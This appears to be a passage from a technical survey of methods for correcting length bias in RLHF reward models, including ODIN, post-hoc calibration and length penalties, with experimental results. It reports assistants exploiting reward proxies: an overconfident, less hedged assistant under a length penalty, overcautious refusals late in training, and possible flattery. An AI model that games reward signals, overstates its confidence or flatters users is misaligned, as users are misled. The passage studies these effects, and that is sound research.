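When a reward model scores a long answer, A, above a short answer, B, the researchers use GPT-4o-mini to shorten A to B's length while keeping its meaning. If the reward model now scores B higher, length probably decided the original comparison, so they add a pair to the training data in which B beats the shortened A. They also use GPT-4o-mini to write a version of A that is equally long but vaguer or less accurate, and add a pair in which A beats it.

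Kim and colleagues started with 50,000 comparisons in which the longer answer had won. In 47% of them, most of the rewrites reversed the reward model's choice. They retrained the model on about 412,000 new pairs and tested it on Chatbot Arena votes in which the winning answer was much shorter. Its agreement with these votes rose from 24.9% to 49.3%.

The retrained reward model was still poor at picking the better of two answers. On RewardBench, a general test of this ability, its average accuracy went from 48.6% to 50.6%, about the same as guessing. On the test's ordinary chat questions, its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. The labels may be part of the reason, because they came from the biased reward model's own ratings of shortened answers and no person checked them.

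Even so, an assistant trained on the new reward model wrote answers 45% shorter than one trained on the original. Its win rate against Llama 2 Chat was 32.6%, compared with 28.5% for the other assistant.

### A reward model with two heads

ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) replaces the reward model's final layer with two, called heads, one for quality and one for length. The heads learn together to predict which of two answers was preferred. Training also pushes the length head's scores to correlate with answer length and the quality head's scores to be uncorrelated with it. The builder then discards the length head and trains the assistant on the quality score.

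Later researchers rebuilt ODIN to compare it with their own methods and got widely different results. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), ODIN lowered preference accuracy from 62.2% to 57.9% and the trained assistant's average answer from 261 to 206 tokens. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no loss of accuracy (70.8% to 70.3%). When the reward model picked the best of eight answers, ODIN cut the average length from 170 to 123 tokens. In Kim and colleagues' version, answers were half as long, but the win rate fell from 28.5% to 11.3%. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, so these figures could understate ODIN's performance.

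ODIN measures the linear correlation between score and length. But Zhao and colleagues found that the score rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, rose more slowly up to 200, and then showed no clear pattern. They therefore trained a small network to predict the score from length alone, and trained the reward model to keep its scores from correlating with that prediction.

This raised accuracy from 58.7% to 67.4% on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, but lowered it from 80.1% to 71.2% where they had preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy fell slightly, to 69.0%, because people had preferred the longer answer more often. The selected answers were 14% shorter than with the uncorrected reward model, and their win rate against the starting model's answers rose from 74.0% to 75.3%.

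### Correcting a finished reward model

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) corrected the scores afterward because retraining is expensive. They score a large set of answers, fit a smooth curve of average score against length, and subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from its score. If 600-character answers score 1.8 on average and 1,800-character answers score 2.7, a short answer that scored 2.4 gets 0.6 and a long one that scored 3.0 gets 0.3, so the short answer now ranks higher.

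The method treats the whole difference between the averages as bias, so it assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. That assumption is wrong if the longer answers in the set really are more useful.

Across 33 reward models, the correction raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.1 points. Huang and colleagues also corrected for the number of headings, lists and bold passages, which added 1.9 points. When they trained Llama 3 8B on the length-corrected scores, its answers averaged 1,867 characters, compared with 2,404 when they used the original scores.

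Fein and colleagues instead changed the reward model's internal representation, a long list of numbers that its final layer turns into a score. They averaged the representations of verbose correct math solutions, did the same for concise correct solutions to the same problems, and took the difference. Scaled to a length of one, this difference is a direction, p, that distinguishes wordy answers from brief ones. They then replaced each new answer's representation h with

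h − (p · h)p

where p · h measures how far h extends along that direction. After the subtraction, every answer measures zero along p, so the final layer can't use it. In their math test, this narrowed the gap between verbose and concise solutions both for the older reward model that favored long ones and for newer ones that penalized them. Accuracy on concise solutions didn't fall.

Lamparth and colleagues retested both methods by generating 64 answers to each question and having each of five reward models pick one. On general requests, the fitted curve cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to all questions. But among answers to the same question, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Removing the direction lowered this same-question average to about 0.04.

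The curve may fail when comparing answers to the same question because it mixes answers to different questions. If hard math problems tend to produce long answers with low scores, the curve slopes down, and subtracting it gives long answers extra points even against shorter answers to the same problem. On math problems, all five reward models favored longer answers after the correction. One of them, AllenAI-Llama-8B, picked a correct solution 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%. Removing the direction improved the older DeBERTa model from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the other four by at most 0.2 points.

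### A charge for each token

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token or character. Huang and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, so an answer 1,000 characters longer needs a score one point higher to offset the penalty. This raised RewardBench accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average and reduced Llama 3's answers from 2,404 to 1,989 characters.

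The right size for a length penalty depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary. In a ranking of 184 language models, the same penalty did not change one reward model's results but made another's agree less with human votes. The penalty can also overcorrect. Gemma 2's answers grew from 1,521 to 2,365 characters after training with the original rewards, but shrank to 1,491 with the penalty.

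Huang and colleagues also measured the trained assistants' average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Llama 3 scored 62.7 before preference training and 60.5 after training on the original rewards. It scored 61.8 when trained with the length penalty and 61.9 with the fitted curve. In all four combinations of assistant and reward model, preference training lowered the average score, and reducing the reward for length recovered part of the loss.

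### When people want the longer answer

A uniform correction can reverse a bias. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested several corrections on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs of answers. In some pairs the better answer has the richer style, and in others it has the plainer one. The table shows how often the reward model FsfairX chose the better answer.

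| Correction | Better answer has richer style | Similar styles | Better answer has plainer style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Charge per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Fitted length curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Editing selected neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The fitted curve replaced a preference for rich style with a preference for plain style and left overall accuracy unchanged. Shinoda and colleagues' method holds the neurons most closely tied to length and formatting at their typical values. It avoids the trade-off here mainly because it changes little. After training, Llama 3's answers averaged 2,345 characters with this method and 2,368 without it.

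Bu and colleagues argue that the right correction depends on the question. Someone who writes "explain to me like I'm five" probably wants more text than someone who asks what gives garlic its spice. Their reward model adds a third head that reads only the question and sets a weight, w:

score = quality score + w(question) × length score

A larger w means that length raises the reward more, while a w near zero means that length has little effect. The model learns these weights from the comparisons, without a rule about which questions need detail.

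On comparisons that Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive, the uncorrected reward model picked the wrong answer 19% of the time, ODIN 45% and the adaptive model 30%. On the other comparisons, the error rates were 64%, 39% and 47%, respectively. The adaptive model's overall accuracy was 63.2%, slightly above the uncorrected model's 62.2%. The assistant trained with the adaptive model averaged 228 tokens per answer, compared with 261 for the one trained with the uncorrected model. GPT-4o rated the first assistant's answers better 37% of the time, worse 28% of the time and tied in the rest.

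This is promising, but the comparisons were sorted by the relative lengths of the winning and losing answers, and nobody was asked how much detail each question needed. If raters chose some long answers only because they looked thorough, the adaptive model may have learned to keep that bias. GPT-4o may share it.

BiasReducer, a method from Liu and colleagues, adapts the correction to each collection of questions instead of each question. It identifies which surface features most affect the scores in a collection and adjusts the reward model's final layer accordingly. It raised average agreement with the votes in Arena-StyleConflict by 18 points, to 51%. Assistants trained on one corrected reward model were less wordy, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality as similar. But BiasReducer chooses its corrections without using data on which answers people preferred, so it can't distinguish questions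 where length should affect the score from those where it shouldn't.

### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Even a correction that shortens answers as intended can make them worse in another way. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the reward

reward-model score − λ × tokens/100

and compared λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. At λ = 8, cutting an answer by 34 tokens raises its reward by 2.7 points if the score stays the same.

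They then asked each assistant 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that each answer was right. They also gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
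| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy. At λ = 8, the assistant was 84% confident on average but right 41% of the time. Its confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When one of each was picked at random, the assistant was more confident in the correct one 65% of the time, down from 72% without the penalty.

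The runs at λ = 0 had the same reward model and training but showed none of these losses, so the length penalty must have caused them. The size of the effect is less certain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and most of the changes at λ = 4 could be due to chance. The experiment also covers only one small assistant, one reward model and one set of training questions.

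Lamparth and colleagues suggest, but didn't directly test, that the length penalty discourages hedging. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" adds tokens, and reward models already score hedged answers lower, so dropping the phrase both reduces the penalty and raises the score. This explains the rise in confidence better than the much larger fall in accuracy, since leaving out a hedge doesn't make an answer wrong.

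They call the result bias substitution. A correction reduces the reward for one surface feature, the assistant's use of another shifts, and true quality stays the same or falls. Overcorrection also lowers quality, but no other surface feature shifts. For example, a length penalty might make the assistant leave out the safe storage time for rice and change nothing else. A weaker penalty may fix overcorrection, and a builder can check by trying several strengths. With substitution, the builder also has to deal with the feature that replaced length.

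It is hard to predict which feature that will be. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues, who found overcautious refusals late in training with a similar penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a reward for brevity could encourage flattery. However, the λ experiment showed no significant change in how often the assistant gave way to users.

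### Why a fixed test cannot confirm success

A fixed test set of previously collected answers can show that a corrected reward model no longer favors length among those answers. But training uses answers that the starting model writes, and length may correlate with different features in them.

The proof by Lamparth and colleagues keeps the test set, the reward model, the correction and even the true quality of every answer the same, and changes only the starting model. No score on the test set changes, because the starting model plays no part in it. But the trained assistants can differ, as the covariance formula from the theory section shows. If the quantities are jointly normal, removing a reward of w per standard deviation of length changes the average of any other feature by

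−(w/β) × its covariance with length among the starting model's answers.

In the illustration below, w/β is 1 and every feature has a standard deviation of 1, so each change equals the correlation with its sign reversed.

| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Success |
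| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Improvement with a side effect |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Bias substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

All four cases have identical test scores, so those scores can't be used to distinguish them. Adding questions or measuring more features on the test set doesn't help, because the missing information is about the starting model's answers.

Many tests also check only which answer scores higher. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but the effect on training is the same as doubling β, so the assistant changes less.

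Answers from the trained assistant supply the missing information. A builder can train one assistant with the correction and one without it, give both the same questions, and compare their average quality and other surface features. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the changes in quality and in those features are enough to identify which of the four results occurred. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting model. Picking the best of many answers approximates a full training run at lower cost.

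The guarantee depends on a sound measure of quality, and it covers only the features the builder tracks. Fixed tests are still useful for choosing which reward models to try. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those from reinforcement learning.

They also surveyed 30 published correction methods and found that none had the evidence needed to confirm success. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including the direction-removal method that some of the same researchers had developed. The developers of another 12 reported better answers from the trained or selected model but didn't adequately track other surface features. The developers of the remaining 13 didn't measure whether the final answers improved. None measured the assistant's confidence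 after the correction, although a penalty for length is likely to affect it.

### Rewards with more than one goal

These corrections try to stop length from counting as quality. A builder could instead state separately what matters and how much length may cost. For questions with a checkable answer, the reward can depend on correctness first:

reward = 1 − 0.05 × tokens/100 if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

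A correct 300-token answer earns 0.85, a correct 900-token answer earns 0.55, and a wrong answer earns 0. A short wrong answer therefore can't outscore either correct one, as it can when a developer subtracts a length penalty from a reward model's score. But the penalty can still favor less accurate answers. If the extra 600 tokens raise the chance of being right from 50% to 60%, the expected reward falls from 0.43 to 0.33, so training favors the shorter answer. The chance would have to rise above about 77% for the longer answer to earn a higher expected reward.

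In Wen and colleagues' experiment, models trained to win approval became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Accuracy rose when the researchers rewarded correctness instead. That reward didn't penalize length, so the experiment doesn't show how much shortening answers by a given amount would reduce accuracy. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers, which doesn't exist for advice about a landlord or poor sleep.

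The builder can also set a budget, such as an average of 300 tokens per answer, raising the length penalty when the average goes over budget and lowering it when the average falls below. A budget in tokens, seconds or dollars is easier for an operator to choose than a penalty in reward points, and the method adjusts automatically to the scale of the reward model's scores. Because the budget applies to the average, the assistant can still give long answers where they earn the most reward. But once the penalty settles, the ideal assistant is the same as it would be if the penalty had been fixed at that value from the start. A token budget could therefore produce the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues found, unless the builder also sets a minimum for accuracy.

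The user can choose the length instead. Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward peaks at a target length, which could be set from the user's request, and it could form one part of a larger reward. The closest evidence comes from instructions and settings, not from training with such a reward. Alyosify and colleagues' 200-word instruction saved time and tokens but left more answers incomplete. Artificial Analysis measured benchmark scores, waiting time and cost at each of GPT-6 Astra's effort settings, which mostly change the hidden reasoning. Bu and colleagues varied the weight given to length according to the question, but they tested the resulting assistant only against GPT-4o's preferences.

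Most of the other corrections have a similar gap. Kim, Zhao, Shinoda and Liu and their colleagues assessed the trained assistants mainly through preference judgments or ratings from language models. Huang and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues also counted correct answers. All of these teams reported length, from which an operator can estimate waiting time and cost, but none reported retention. A company could check retention with a final A/B test and release the shorter version only if the test finds no meaningful drop in the share of users who stay.
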